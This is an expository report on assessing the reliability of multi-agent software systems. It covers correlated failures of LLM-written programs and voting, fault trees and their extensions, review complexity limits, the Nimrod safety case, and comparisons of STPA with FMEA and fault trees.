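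Voting helps less when programs fail on the same inputs. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models write programs for 224 problems and simulated votes among the results. The average chance of a fully correct program rose from 88% for one program to 91% for a vote of five. That was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently, and the share was 24% when all five came from the same model. Changing the prompt made little difference. Failures overlapped more on inputs at the edge of what the problem allowed, where a second program would be most useful.

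Nogueira and colleagues also found that stronger models had more distinctive failures. This result and Kim and colleagues' seemingly contradictory one can both be true, because Nogueira and colleagues measured whether two programs fail the same tests, while Kim and colleagues measured whether two wrong answers match. Neither result shows which two models would make the best pair of payment checkers.

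A majority vote that scores lower than the best single model is weaker evidence of shared errors than it looks. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best of them scored 90.5% alone, and attributes the shortfall to correlated errors. The models that failed a question did choose the same wrong option 87% of the time. But weak models can outvote a strong one even if all their errors are independent. For example, if one model is right 99% of the time and two others are each right 70% of the time, the majority will be right only about 91% of the time.

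The company can measure the overlap for its own checkers by giving both the same drafts. In 100,000 tasks, checker A would miss about 100 errors. If β is 10%, checker B would miss about ten of those, while under independence it would probably miss none. It is much harder to show with 95% confidence that both miss an error less than once in a million tasks, because they would have to work through about 3 million tasks without a joint failure. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that, at the extreme reliability life-critical systems need, experiments cannot justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They don't think subjective arguments are strong enough either.

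### What an ordinary tree cannot express

Faulkner and Nicholson also discuss single-point and common-cause failures, for what they call "Engineered Agents". They add that relationships between agents can produce adaptation, feedback loops and spontaneous order. These are harder to show in a fault tree than a shared cause is.

An AND gate in a fault tree records that several events all happened, but not when or in what order. Suppose the company adds a monitor that freezes suspicious payments. If the monitor crashes on Monday and both checkers miss an error on Tuesday, the company loses the money. If the checkers miss the error on Monday, the monitor freezes the payment, and a crash on Tuesday does no harm. The gate counts both sequences as losses, so the tree overstates the risk. It may understate the risk if the monitor works but takes five minutes to react to a payment that takes two.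 Bozzano notes that fault trees and FMEA lack comprehensive support for analysing how failures spread over time.

**Feedback loops.** The branches of a fault tree run in one direction, from causes to the top event, so no event can be among its own causes. In the booksellers' price spiral, each price was a cause of the same seller's next price. Checking agents could form a slower loop. If each checker learned to spend less effort when the other rarely objected, both would gradually check less carefully, and neither would still have a fixed failure rate of one in 1,000. An analyst could draw a separate layer of the tree for every week, but would first need to know how the two rates change together, which can't be worked out from the tree. *Failure Logic Modelling* (Lisagor, 2010), a thesis on methods that build fault trees from component models, lists strong circular dependencies among the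 limitations.

A fault tree has a fixed list of basic events, so it does not adapt when agents join or leave. If the company starts extra checkers at busy times, or lets an agent hand work to new agents, a tree drawn for two checkers describes the system for only part of the day. Twenty agents that can each be present or absent form more than a million possible teams. Lisagor found that existing methods of this kind had to be modified to adequately model systems that reconfigure themselves, and he extended them to do so. His extension helps if someone can describe the possible configurations in advance, but much less if the agents themselves decide who joins.

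### What a tree can record once someone has thought of it

Harm without any failure is a different sort of problem, because the notation does not rule it out. Suppose a fraudster sends a convincing letter saying that a supplier has changed banks. Every part of the system then works as designed: a clerk follows the procedure and updates the company's records, the drafting agent copies the new account number, both checkers confirm that it matches the records, and the release program waits for their approval.

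The tree in effect gives a probability of zero to any event that nobody has thought to include. Bozzano writes that fault tree analysis works with faults "identified beforehand". An analyst who thought of "the records contain a fraudster's account number" could easily add it to the tree. It would be a minimal cut set of one event, and probably a larger risk than the other cut sets combined. The Mars Polar Lander's false landing signals could have been added to a fault tree just as easily, if anyone had connected them with the engine shutdown.

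The probability of a fraudulent letter is also harder to estimate than the probability that a worn valve will fail, because how often a fraudster writes depends partly on whether earlier letters worked. Last year's rate may therefore be a poor guide to next year's.

A better notation can let a fault tree express more, but analysts still have to identify the events to include. Using the notation may lead them to ask questions that uncover a missing event.

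### What the extensions repair

Dynamic fault trees add gates that depend on order. A priority-AND gate responds only if its inputs occur in a given sequence, so it can distinguish a monitor that crashed before the checkers' mistake from one that crashed afterwards. Timed failure propagation graphs, which Bozzano reviews, put a minimum and maximum delay on each link between a fault and its effects. They can also limit a link to particular modes of operation, which lets them cover changes between known modes. Engineers can check such a graph against a formal model of the system to see whether the graph includes every way a failure can spread in that model. Both methods still start from faults that someone has listed.

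**Component fault trees** give each component its own small tree, with inputs and outputs for the failures that pass between components. Höfig, Joanni and colleagues (2018), in *Model-based Reliability and Safety*, compared them with ordinary fault trees in two anonymised industrial systems. Changes were easier to make because each stayed within one component's tree. The connections also gave teams a reason to question each other, because the team responsible for a component had to explain what might cause any wrong signal it could send to another team's component. This could reveal a forgotten event, though Höfig and colleagues didn't count how often it did.

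With component fault trees, an analyst can model a redundant part by copying its tree. The copy doesn't show what the two parts share, so the analyst must still study common causes separately. These trees also don't address timing, loops or changing membership. Höfig and colleagues report that approval bodies still expect classic trees, and that the classic tree the team generated from component trees was logically correct but hard to read. The expectation of classic trees also helps explain why dynamic fault trees are rare in industry.

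Bayesian networks replace a fault tree's gates with tables of conditional probabilities, which makes partial dependence much easier to represent. For example, an analyst can state that checker B misses 10% of the errors that checker A misses, without naming the cause. A network can also include several kinds of failure for each agent and combine test results with earlier estimates. But its arrows can't form a loop either, and the analyst still has to choose the nodes.

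In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) apply such a network to language-model agents. They test each agent on several kinds of input and estimate its failure probability under many different starting assumptions, which gives an interval instead of a single number. They then put the low and high ends of these intervals into the network, which represents how the agents' answers combine, and weight the results by how often each kind of input is likely to occur. The network includes a common-cause factor and allows for failures of the voter that combines the answers.

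The researchers tried it on a system that reads web pages from the European Chemicals Agency and extracts the official hazard statements for a substance. Three models read the same page, and a voter kept each statement that a majority reported. They ran each model ten times on nine substances and discarded three calls that failed for technical reasons.

| | Failures in tests | Estimated failure probability |
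|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 90 | 0.05% to 3.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 7 of 87 | 8.2% to 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 90 | 33.9% to 37.7% |
| Vote, calculated from the three models | – | 3.6% to 6.2% |
| Vote, estimated from its actual results | 1 of 90 | 1.2% to 5.0% |

The vote was far better than the weakest model but not clearly better than the best one, because the two weaker models could outvote the best one when they failed together. In the network, at the pessimistic end, the two weaker models fail on substances with several hazard statements with probabilities of 12.9% and 43.7%. If they fail independently, they fail together 5.6% of the time, which accounts for most of the vote's estimated failure rate of 6.9% on these substances. The common-cause factor therefore hardly mattered, unlike in the payment example.

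The voter mattered more. If it failed on 5% of tasks, the vote would lose most of its advantage over the middle model, and adding agents could not bring the system's failure rate below 5%. In a fault tree, the voter's failure would be a minimal cut set with one member, like the release program paying without waiting.

These intervals are probably too narrow, because ten runs on one substance are not independent tests. When Tunctürk and colleagues counted substances instead of runs, the intervals for the vote and the best model overlapped widely. The data also don't show how far the models' failures are correlated. If the failures were independent, both weaker models would be expected to fail together in about three runs. They never did, but the failures were concentrated in so few substances that this could easily have been luck.

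The method improves on a fault tree with a single failure probability per agent, because it carries uncertainty about the agents through to the result and accounts for the possibility that the voter fails. The analyst still has to supply the common-cause factor and the voter's failure rate. The network, as the researchers used it, has a fixed set of agents and doesn't represent feedback or time. They wrote its failure logic by hand.

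The vote failed only once, in a case that this logic omitted. A server error had removed one model's answer, so the two remaining models had to agree, and one of them left out a hazard statement. Tunctürk and colleagues propose generating the logic automatically from the workflow, which would add the rule for a missing answer but not the fraudster's letter, since the letter isn't part of any workflow.

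## Design reviews and documents: how much people can check

A fault tree contains only the events that somebody thought of. A design review gives other people a chance to think of the rest, and how well they do depends partly on how much there is to check. Many agents can interact in more ways than any group of people could check, which is one argument against relying on reviews. But the total includes many combinations that nobody needs to check.

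### Counting the combinations

The 45 pairs among ten agents are only part of the count, because some problems need three or more. With n agents, the number of groups of at least two is

2ⁿ − n − 1.

Each of n agents is either in a group or out of it, which gives 2ⁿ possibilities. Subtracting the empty group and the n groups with a single member leaves 2ⁿ − n − 1 groups of two or more. Ten agents can form 1,013 such groups, and twenty can form more than a million.

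The order in which agents act can matter too. If k agents take s steps each, the number of orders in which their steps can interleave is

(ks)! / (s!)ᵏ.

Two agents taking five steps each can interleave in 252 orders, three agents in 756,756, and four in about 11.7 billion.

In *Definition and Measurement of Complexity in the Context of Safety Assurance*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Sheard, Konrad and colleagues (2017) assume that a reviewer has about 180 minutes a day, 250 days a year, for reviewing. At one minute per order, one person would need almost 17 years to check the 756,756 orders of three agents. Reviewers don't check every order, and they miss bugs that depend on a rare order of events. Some of these bugs have passed design reviews at Amazon.

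### Why most combinations don't matter

Suppose three agents pay invoices from a shared budget. Each reads an invoice, works out the amount, looks up the remaining budget, records the new budget and writes to its own log. Only the third and fourth steps involve anything the agents share. The order in which different agents do the other steps doesn't affect the result, so a reviewer can ignore it. That leaves two steps for each agent, which can interleave in 6!/(2!)³ = 90 orders.

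The final budget figure is correct in only six of these 90 orders, those in which each agent finishes its update before the next one looks up the budget. If two agents both look up a budget of $1,000 before either has changed it, and each pays $300, both will write down $700 although only $400 is left. A rule that only one agent at a time may look up and change the budget excludes the other 84 orders, so a reviewer doesn't need to go through them. Checking that the agents follow this rule is manageable.

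The number of combinations is therefore a poor measure of how hard a system is to review. The IET's *Safely managing the emergent properties of complex systems*, guidance from a British engineering institution, likewise holds that complexity depends on the nature of the interactions, not on the number of parts or interactions.

The shortcut depends on a complete list of what the agents share. If all three use the same language model and the provider limits requests per minute, one agent's invoice reading can delay another's budget update. The analysis would then have to include these steps, even though they looked independent.

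### When contracts keep review manageable

Engineers can also design a system so that fewer interactions matter, for example with assume-guarantee contracts. McGeorge and Glomsrud's example, an abstract system of three components, needs eight arguments: four to show that the system and each component satisfy their own contracts, and four to connect the contracts to each other.

The number of arguments grows with the number of components and assumptions, far more slowly than the number of possible groups. Changes are also easier to review. If a supplier replaces a component with one that keeps the same contract, the arguments about the other components still hold.

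Suppose ten purchasing agents share a budget of $100,000 a day, and each is designed to spend no more than $10,000 a day. Reviewers can check each agent separately and then add up the ten limits. They don't have to examine any of the 1,013 possible groups of two or more agents, because no group can exceed the budget if every agent stays within its limit. If someone adds an eleventh agent with the same limit, reviewers can see that the total is now $110,000, which is over the budget.

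This works because the contracts cover the property that matters, each agent meets its contract without relying on the others, and the contracts together are enough to meet the whole system's requirements. It can fail in several ways.

The contracts may leave something out. For example, all ten agents could stay well within their budgets but order the same scarce part on the same morning, leaving the supplier with none for the company's most urgent job. McGeorge and Glomsrud rely on subject experts to judge whether the contracts are complete.

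Assumptions can also be circular. Suppose one agent promises to deliver its forecast on time if it gets another agent's sales figures on time, and the other promises to deliver the figures on time if it gets the forecast on time. These contracts allow both agents to be on time but don't guarantee it, because if both are late, neither has broken its contract.

An agent that learned its behaviour may meet its contract only most of the time. If each of the ten agents stays within its limit on 99% of days, and their lapses are independent, all ten do so on only about 90% of days. If the lapses have a common cause, such as a model update that makes every agent misread a currency, there may be fewer days with overspending but much more of it on each. A complete contract is also hard to write for an agent that accepts any message in ordinary language, because its designers can't list everything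 another agent might ask it to do.

McGeorge and Glomsrud draw on industry experience but report no trial comparing modular review with ordinary review. Modular safety cases have existed since about 2001, but Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021) wrote in *Safety Cases* that their wider adoption "remains an open question".

### Counting the ways an error can spread

The FAA wanted to know how complex an aircraft's electronics could become before it became impossible to assure their safety. Sheard and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, first considered measures of size, such as lines of code, but found no clear link between size and safety. They decided to measure the safety case instead, because reviewers must follow up every way an error could pass from one component to another (Sheard 2017, *Measuring Complexity for System Safety Assurance*, a talk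 about the project). Each of these ways needs its own sub-argument in the safety case, so counting them gives an estimate of how much there is to review.

The measure, called error propagation complexity, is

C = Σᵢ Σⱼ Σₖ Fᵢⱼₖ × Rᵢⱼₖ.

The first sum runs over the system's modes, such as take-off and landing, the second over its components, and the third over the points where an error can leave a component, such as an output port. F is the number of kinds of failure that can leave the component through that point in that mode, and R is the number of components they can reach.

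In an aircraft's wheel brake system, for example, there are two command units with two outputs each. One output leads to one component and the other to three, and each output can pass on one kind of failure. Each unit therefore adds 1 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 4 to the total, so the two contribute 8 of the system's 34.

| System | Components | Error propagation complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Stepper motor that controls engine thrust, two designs | 5 | 16 and 17 |
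| Wheel brakes, two designs | 17 to 20 | 30 to 34 |
| Top level of a hypothetical aircraft, in flight mode | 28 | about 200 |

These scores support the objection to counting every combination. Twenty components form 380 pairs if the direction of influence matters, but the wheel brake system has at most 34 connections along which an error could pass directly. The hypothetical aircraft has only eight more components than the brakes but about six times the score, so counting components can also understate the difference between systems.

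To find a limit, Sheard and colleagues imagined an avionics system with 100 small, 30 medium and 10 large subsystems, modelled on these three examples. Its total score was 5,110. They assumed reviewers would have to consider every propagation for 30 hazards in two modes, and estimated a team of four would need 3 to 10 years, or 2.4 to 7.8 staff-years per 1,000 points.

They then compared this with a real budget. The FAA had spent about 200,000 staff hours, or 100 staff-years, on certifying the Boeing 787, and they assumed that half of this went on avionics. Those 50 staff-years would cover a score of about 6,400 at the slower rate and about 21,000 at the faster rate. They therefore tentatively classed systems scoring below 6,400 as assurable, those above 21,000 as too complex to assure, and those in between as borderline.

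These limits are very uncertain, and Sheard and colleagues ask readers to treat them with great caution. They hadn't yet tried the formula on a full-scale aircraft. For the faster rate, one of the researchers timed two readings of each of two short safety cases, and the readings took between 5.7 and 11 minutes. The slower rate comes from experience of inspecting design documents at four pages an hour. An appendix that uses slightly different assumptions puts the lower limit at 2,500.

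The limits also depend on the budget. If review time grows in proportion to the score, an authority that doubled its staff would double its limits. This may be optimistic, because Sheard and colleagues also point out that people have a limited ability to assemble a big picture from small pieces. But they expect that a score too high to manage with unorganised evidence would be easy to handle if the evidence were presented as a structured argument.

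The score can greatly understate differences in difficulty. The better of the two stepper motor designs scored only about 6% lower, although Sheard and colleagues judged that the worse one took two to three times as much effort to review. The worse design allowed an error that required extra arguments about several other components, and the formula didn't count those arguments.

For software agents, the formula's result depends heavily on which agents can message which others. The table assumes that each agent can send three kinds of wrong message and that the system has one mode. It compares a system in which every agent can message every other with one in which all messages go through a coordinator, which can also send the same three kinds of wrong message to each agent.

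| Agents | All can message each other | All messages go through a coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 270 | 60 |
| 50 | 7,350 | 300 |
| 100 | 29,700 | 600 |

On the FAA study's assumptions, a hundred agents that can all message each other would be too complex to assure, while the same agents with a coordinator would be well within the limit. But the arguments about the coordinator would be harder to review, because any agent's mistake could reach all the others through the coordinator.

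A more serious problem is that the formula counts only failures. Neither of the two booksellers' pricing programs could fail in a way that mattered to the spiral, so the pair would score zero. Sheard and colleagues recognised this gap and left emergent behaviour among properly working components to future research. Their measure estimates how long it takes to review the ways failures spread, and reviewing harmful interactions that involve no failure would take additional time.

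### How many flaws reviewers find

Reviewers who have enough time may still miss flaws. Sheard and colleagues recommend three inspectors as the "sweet spot" for finding a large percentage of defects. They base this number on years of experience with software designs, not on an experiment. They didn't measure how many defects the reader found in their timing trials, but they suggest doing so in future trials.

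They also propose a check that any review team could use, in which one member plants defects in the material before the others read it. Suppose this person plants 20 defects, and the others find 15 of them along with 45 real ones. If real defects are as easy to find as planted ones, the team has found about three quarters of the real defects, and about 15 remain. However, people can plant only the kinds of defect they know about. The 20 planted defects can't include an interaction that nobody has imagined, so the team may be much worse at finding such interactions than the result suggests.

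An additional reviewer helps less when reviewers tend to miss the same flaws. The next table illustrates this with invented numbers. In both the middle and right-hand columns, a single reviewer finds 40% of the flaws on average. In the middle column, all flaws are equally hard to find and reviewers find them independently. In the right-hand column, half the flaws are easy to find and half are hard, and each reviewer finds 70% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones.

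| Reviewers | Flaws found if all are equally hard | Flaws found if half are easy and half hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 64% | 55% |
| 3 | 78% | 62% |
| 4 | 87% | 67% |
| 10 | 99% | 83% |

The right-hand column is probably closer to real reviews. Knight and Leveson's programmers made some of the same mistakes without talking to each other, and reviewers very likely share blind spots too. In that column, even ten reviewers miss about a third of the hard flaws.

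Adding a specialist can help more than adding another ordinary reviewer. Suppose the third reviewer is a specialist who finds half of the hard flaws and 70% of the easy ones. The team then finds 78% of all flaws, about as many as eight ordinary reviewers would. This fits the Aerospace Corporation's finding about missing expertise on review teams. In a multi-agent system, the right specialist may be someone who knows how several teams' agents work together. A project that divides its reviews by component may not have such a person.

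Shared blind spots can also make a team overconfident. Two reviewers can estimate the total number of flaws by multiplying their counts and dividing by the number of flaws they both found. If a design has 100 flaws, half easy and half hard as before, each reviewer will find about 40, including about 25 that both find. The estimate is 40 × 40 / 25 = 64 flaws. Together they have found 55, so they would expect about nine more, although 45 remain.

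### When the file doesn't match the system

Even a reviewer who catches every flaw in a document learns only about the system it describes. Suppose the safety case for a group of payment agents includes a monitor that freezes suspicious transfers. The monitor is clearly described, its test results are good, and someone has signed every page. If an operator switched the monitor off last month because it delayed too many payments, the safety case is still complete and consistent, but it no longer matches the running system. A reviewer could discover this only by looking at the system itself.

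The best-known case of misplaced trust in a safety file is the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave led the inquiry that produced *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In *Zen and Safety Cases*, a later speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that the fire began in part of the lower fuselage when fuel leaked onto hot pipes. The crew couldn't reach that area, and it had no automatic fire suppression.

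The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft, with the technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The Review found that the safety case had missed the key dangers and called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" (quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*).

According to the Review's executive summary, which appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Nobody had properly assessed H73, the fire hazard most relevant to the accident, and the safety case contained factual errors. Producing it had become a paperwork exercise. Anyone who took the existence of a safety case to mean that engineers had dealt with the aircraft's hazards was therefore trusting a document that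 did not reflect the real aircraft.

The danger on the Nimrod came from a single pair of hazards, a fuel leak and a hot pipe, rather than from too many combinations to check. A careful reader could have seen from the hazard log that the work was unfinished. But the file lacked some of the necessary evidence. According to the Review's chapter on management (copy available from UKMAMS OBA, an association of former Royal Air Force personnel), nobody had monitored trends in leaks or analysed past failures of the ducts. The chapter also describes growing financial and operational pressure on the people responsible for the fleet. More reviewers with the same documents could have found the gaps, but they would have needed records from the aircraft to judge how likely a fire was.

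Habli and colleagues later asked whether safety cases work. British rules already required them in fields such as defence, nuclear power and rail, and researchers had developed notations, software tools and mathematical methods for them. Yet Habli and colleagues found very little research on whether the money and effort spent on safety cases would do more good elsewhere. The main study of how well safety cases work relied on interviews and on literature that included few systematic experiments. They warned that, without better evidence, advocates of safety cases risk "a crisis of legitimacy".

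Few other safety methods have better evidence than safety cases, and accidents are too rare to make comparisons easy, so Habli and colleagues didn't conclude that safety cases are useless. They proposed comparing a structured safety case with a detailed hazard log and with the usual certification records for aircraft software, and counting software-related safety events over five years. They suggested that a more rigorous argument may add very little for familiar wheel brake software but reduce safety events for software that taxis an aircraft without a pilot. If so, multi-agent systems could be among those that benefit most, because they are also unfamiliar. But Habli and colleagues acknowledged that the study would be expensive and companies would be unlikely to pay for the same assurance work twice.

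Some of the weaknesses seen in the Nimrod case persist. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) lists confirmation bias, assurance after the fact and safety cases treated as a paperwork exercise among the problems of current practice. He expects a better process to help more than new notations or tools, and in his method, people look for ways the system may be unsafe. A team that looks only for evidence of safety can usually find some, even for a dangerous system.

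### Whether machines raise the limit

Software can do some of this work. Sheard and colleagues recommend automating the calculation of their measure, and McGeorge and Glomsrud note that a program could turn a set of contracts into templates for the arguments. Filling in those templates takes knowledge of the system and is harder to automate. McGeorge and Glomsrud suggest that language models could help experts do this, but they didn't test the idea.

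The number of agents that people can check grows more slowly than the speed of review. Suppose a model made review ten times as fast, raising the FAA study's limits to 64,000 and 210,000. If every agent can message every other and each can send three kinds of wrong message, the largest system below the lower limit would grow from 46 agents to 146. If reviewers had to examine every possible group of agents, a team that could just manage ten agents could then manage only thirteen. Dividing the system better, for example by sending messages through a coordinator, could help more than faster review.

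People would also have to check whatever the model flagged. If it flagged a tenth of 64,000 propagations, that would be 6,400, as many as the lower limit allows people to check without a model. Nobody would read the other 57,600, so confidence in them would depend on how many flaws the model misses. A team could estimate this by planting defects, as it can for human reviewers, but in both cases the estimate would leave out interactions nobody has imagined, because nobody can plant them.

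Kim and colleagues found that language models often choose the same wrong answer, so asking several models to review the same design may not help much. A model and a person might miss different flaws, so a model could be a valuable extra reviewer even if it found fewer flaws than the person. The same reasoning applies to models that help with STPA.

Automation could also remove a benefit of writing and reviewing safety cases by hand. Habli and colleagues suggest that safety cases may work partly by helping engineers understand their own system better. If so, a company that has one model write the safety case and another review it might get a tidier document but have engineers who know less about the system.

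A model could review documents like the Nimrod's and list every open hazard and contradiction within minutes, including those in tedious sections that people might skip. But it would have the same file as the human reviewers, so it could not detect a fuel leak that nobody had recorded.

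## Hazard analysis of the whole control structure

In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the reviewer starts from a list of commands and works out when each one would be dangerous. Some commands are dangerous even when every part works, so STPA can lead reviewers to hazards they would not find by going through a list of parts and thinking mostly about how each one could break.

Nancy Leveson, who had earlier tested N-version programming with Knight, developed STPA. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she recalls becoming discouraged around 2000 because engineers were diligently analysing the safety of their systems with little apparent effect on accidents. She concluded that fault trees and FMEA rested on assumptions from a simpler, analogue world.

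### Safety as a control problem

In Leveson's account, an accident happens when nothing keeps a system within safe limits. *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems* applies this account to cases as different as the Mars Polar Lander, whose software didn't adequately control its descent speed, and a public health system that didn't control the contamination of milk with melamine. A broken part can cause such a failure of control, but so can a missing rule or wrong information.

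Analysts describe the system as a set of control loops. In each loop a controller, which can be a program, a person or an organisation, gives commands to a process and receives feedback about it. From the feedback the controller forms a process model, its picture of the current state of the process, which it uses to choose commands. A working thermostat in direct sunlight, for example, turns off the heating in a cold room because its process model wrongly represents the room as warm. Thomas (2013) notes that accidents often occur when the process model is incorrect.

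Thomas (2024) applies this to the lander, whose computer disabled the thrusters because its process model indicated that the craft had landed. An analyst can start to find this problem without knowing about the false signals from the legs, by asking what would happen if the computer disabled the thrusters in the air and then looking for reasons why it might.

### Two agents and an emergency line

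Thomas (2020) divides STPA into four steps. Suppose a company runs a phone line for medical emergencies on a pool of servers that two software agents can change. The capacity agent starts an extra server when callers are waiting. The saving agent switches off any server that has handled no calls for five minutes.

The analysts begin by defining the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Here the loss is that someone in an emergency gets no answer in time, and the hazard is that the pool has too few working servers to handle the calls.

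The next step is to model the control structure by drawing who can command what and what feedback comes back. A duty manager sets the rules for both agents, and both agents command the same pool of servers. The capacity agent receives the number of waiting callers, while the saving agent receives the number of calls each server has handled. The diagram has no arrow between the agents because neither receives the other's commands.

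In the third step, the analysts check every command for conditions that would make it unsafe. A command can be unsafe in four ways, which form the rows of this table.

| | Capacity agent starts a server | Saving agent switches off a server |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | Hazardous if callers are waiting | Wastes money |
| Given wrongly | Wastes money | Hazardous if callers are waiting |
| Given at the wrong time or in the wrong order | Hazardous if the server starts too late for a surge in calls | Hazardous if the server's calls haven't yet moved to another server |
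| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Doesn't apply to a single command | Doesn't apply to a single command |

The last row matters for actions that take time, such as automatic braking, where releasing the brakes too soon could cause a collision.

Most commands are safe in some conditions and dangerous in others. Leveson's *System Safety in Computer-Controlled Automotive Systems* describes an aircraft whose computer balanced the load by releasing bombs and empty fuel tanks, even when the plane was upside down. Whatever it released then fell onto the wing, dented it and rolled off.

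The fourth step is to find scenarios that would lead to each unsafe command. A programming error could make the saving agent switch off a server while callers are waiting, and a fault tree could include that error too. But the agent could also do this if a new server needs six minutes to load its software before it can take calls. Suppose the capacity agent starts a server at 10:00. By 10:05 the server has handled no calls for five minutes, so the saving agent switches it off a minute before it would be ready. Callers are still waiting, so the capacity agent starts another server, which the saving agent switches off at 10:10, and the pool never grows as this repeats.

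Both agents follow their rules and no server is faulty. The saving agent's process model has only two states, busy and idle, and a loading server is neither. The analysts would turn this scenario into a safety constraint, for example that the saving agent must not switch off a server while it is loading. To meet this constraint, the saving agent would need to receive each server's loading status.

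The repair changes the system, so the analysts have to go through the table again. If a server gets stuck while loading, the new rule prevents the saving agent from ever switching it off. Stuck servers could gradually fill a pool that has room for only 20. A time limit on loading would prevent this, but it would have to be longer than six minutes.

A fault tree could also have recorded the conflict once somebody had thought of it. The advantage of STPA is that the analysts had to fill in the cell about wrongly switching off a server. The number of cells also grows slowly. Ten agents with three commands each produce 120 cells, while ten agents can form 1,013 groups of two or more. But each cell can cover many situations, because a command's safety may depend on what the other agents are doing. If each command's safety depends on five yes-or-no conditions, the 120 cells cover 3,840 situations.

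### Normal variation instead of unsafe commands

Erik Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) starts from how work normally varies. Analysts list a system's functions, such as loading a server, and describe each one's input, output, preconditions, resources, controls and available time. They then work out how each output usually varies, and what would happen to other functions if several outputs varied at once. Variations that are harmless separately can reinforce each other, which is the "resonance" in the name.

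On the emergency line, loading might take four minutes on a quiet day and six on a busy one, and both would be normal. The agents would then work well together on every quiet day and interfere with each other only when callers were waiting. An STPA team would have to find this problem by starting from an unsafe command, while a FRAM team could start from the ordinary variation in loading times. FRAM has no list of unsafe command types to prompt the analysts, but it may suit work in which nobody is clearly in control.

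Kaloudi and Li's *Comparison of risk analysis approaches for analyzing emergent misbehavior in autonomous systems* gives a mid-air collision over the Amazon as an example of this kind of accident. They say its root cause was an unexpected combination of variations within the normal range, rather than a catastrophic equipment failure or a human error.

### Comparisons with fault trees and FMEA

Much of the early evidence for STPA comes from its developers. In one case, described in HyungJun Kim's slides on applying STPA to subsea equipment, two people spent three months using STPA to analyse a US missile defence system that had already gone through the standard hazard analyses. According to Leveson, they found so many ways it could launch by accident that deployment and testing were delayed for six months. In many of these scenarios every component worked as intended, but the software lacked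 a rule for some situation, or events coincided in an obscure way. The case shows that the earlier analyses had missed something, but it is weaker evidence that STPA is the better method, because a second team can often find what the first one missed, whatever method it uses.

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where Leveson works, and the Japanese space agency JAXA compared STPA with fault tree analysis on the HTV, an uncrewed spacecraft that carries cargo to the International Space Station. Kim reports that STPA found everything in the fault tree analysis as well as additional hazards. Leveson's list of causes includes component failures, late feedback, wrong directions from the ground and astronauts' mistaken beliefs about the spacecraft's state. But the list gives only kinds of cause, not the number of scenarios, so we can't tell from it how large STPA's advantage was.

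In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) compared STPA with both older methods. They divided 21 students into three groups of seven. Each group used all three methods, each on a different system: a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. The students, who didn't know the hypotheses, had two hours of training in each method and two hours to find software safety requirements with it.

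| | STPA | FMEA | Fault trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all reported requirements | 44% | 33% | 23% |
| Share of requirement types covered | 70% | 60% | 30% |
| Average time | 116 minutes | 94 minutes | 88 minutes |

STPA took the longest but still produced about 10% more requirements per minute than FMEA and 45% more than fault trees. Some groups using STPA may have run out of time, since the limit was 120 minutes. The students didn't find it significantly easier or harder to use than the other methods. So the experiment supports Leveson's claim in her 2011 book that her approach is more effective than current techniques, but not her claims that it is less expensive and easier to use, at least for beginners.

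The sample is effectively nine lists, three for each method, because each group combined its findings into one list. The shares in the first row add up to 100%, so either students never found the same requirement with two methods, or the researchers counted it once for each method. In both cases, the shares don't show how many of the real requirements each method missed. Neither researcher invented STPA, but Abdulkhaleq based his dissertation on it and set out to build an open-source tool for it.

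Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, who did not help develop STPA, got a different result in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (2017). They applied both methods to a system that warns a driver of a possible collision and brakes if the driver doesn't react. FMEA found 21 hazards and STPA found 22. Only 13 were found by both, so STPA missed eight and FMEA missed nine. The two methods took about the same effort, though the researchers estimated this only afterwards.

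This contradicts the claim by Leveson and Thomas that STPA found all the traditional methods' scenarios in every comparison they knew of. But a different person did each analysis alone. Sulaman had done the STPA analysis for an earlier study, *Hazard Analysis Using STPA*, and Beer, a testing consultant, did the FMEA. Their different experience could explain much of why the results differed. Matching the two lists also took judgement, because some STPA hazards were more abstract and each corresponded to two FMEA hazards.

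The overlap gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both analyses missed. The formula used for two reviewers gives a total of 21 × 22 / 13, or about 36 hazards. The analyses found 30, so they missed about six. The true total could be higher if both analysts tended to overlook the same hazards, or lower if each method tends to find hazards that the other doesn't.

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organisation for the electricity industry, compared several methods, including FMEA, fault trees and STPA, for the digital control systems of nuclear power plants. It concluded that no single method could deal with all the hazards, and suggested combining two existing methods rather than inventing another. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, then developed a procedure that combines STPA with fault trees. Sulaman and colleagues' results also support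 using more than one method, because either of their analyses alone would have missed more than a quarter of the hazards they found.

### Objections to the method

**The result depends on what the analyst knows.** Someone who didn't know that a new server takes six minutes to load could conclude that switching off an idle server is always safe. Their table would look complete but omit the hazard. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) acknowledges that new practitioners may get stuck deriving scenarios. He proposes a more formal procedure, partly so that reviewers can check whether the scenarios are complete. The procedure gives analysts more guidance, but they still have to know the system.

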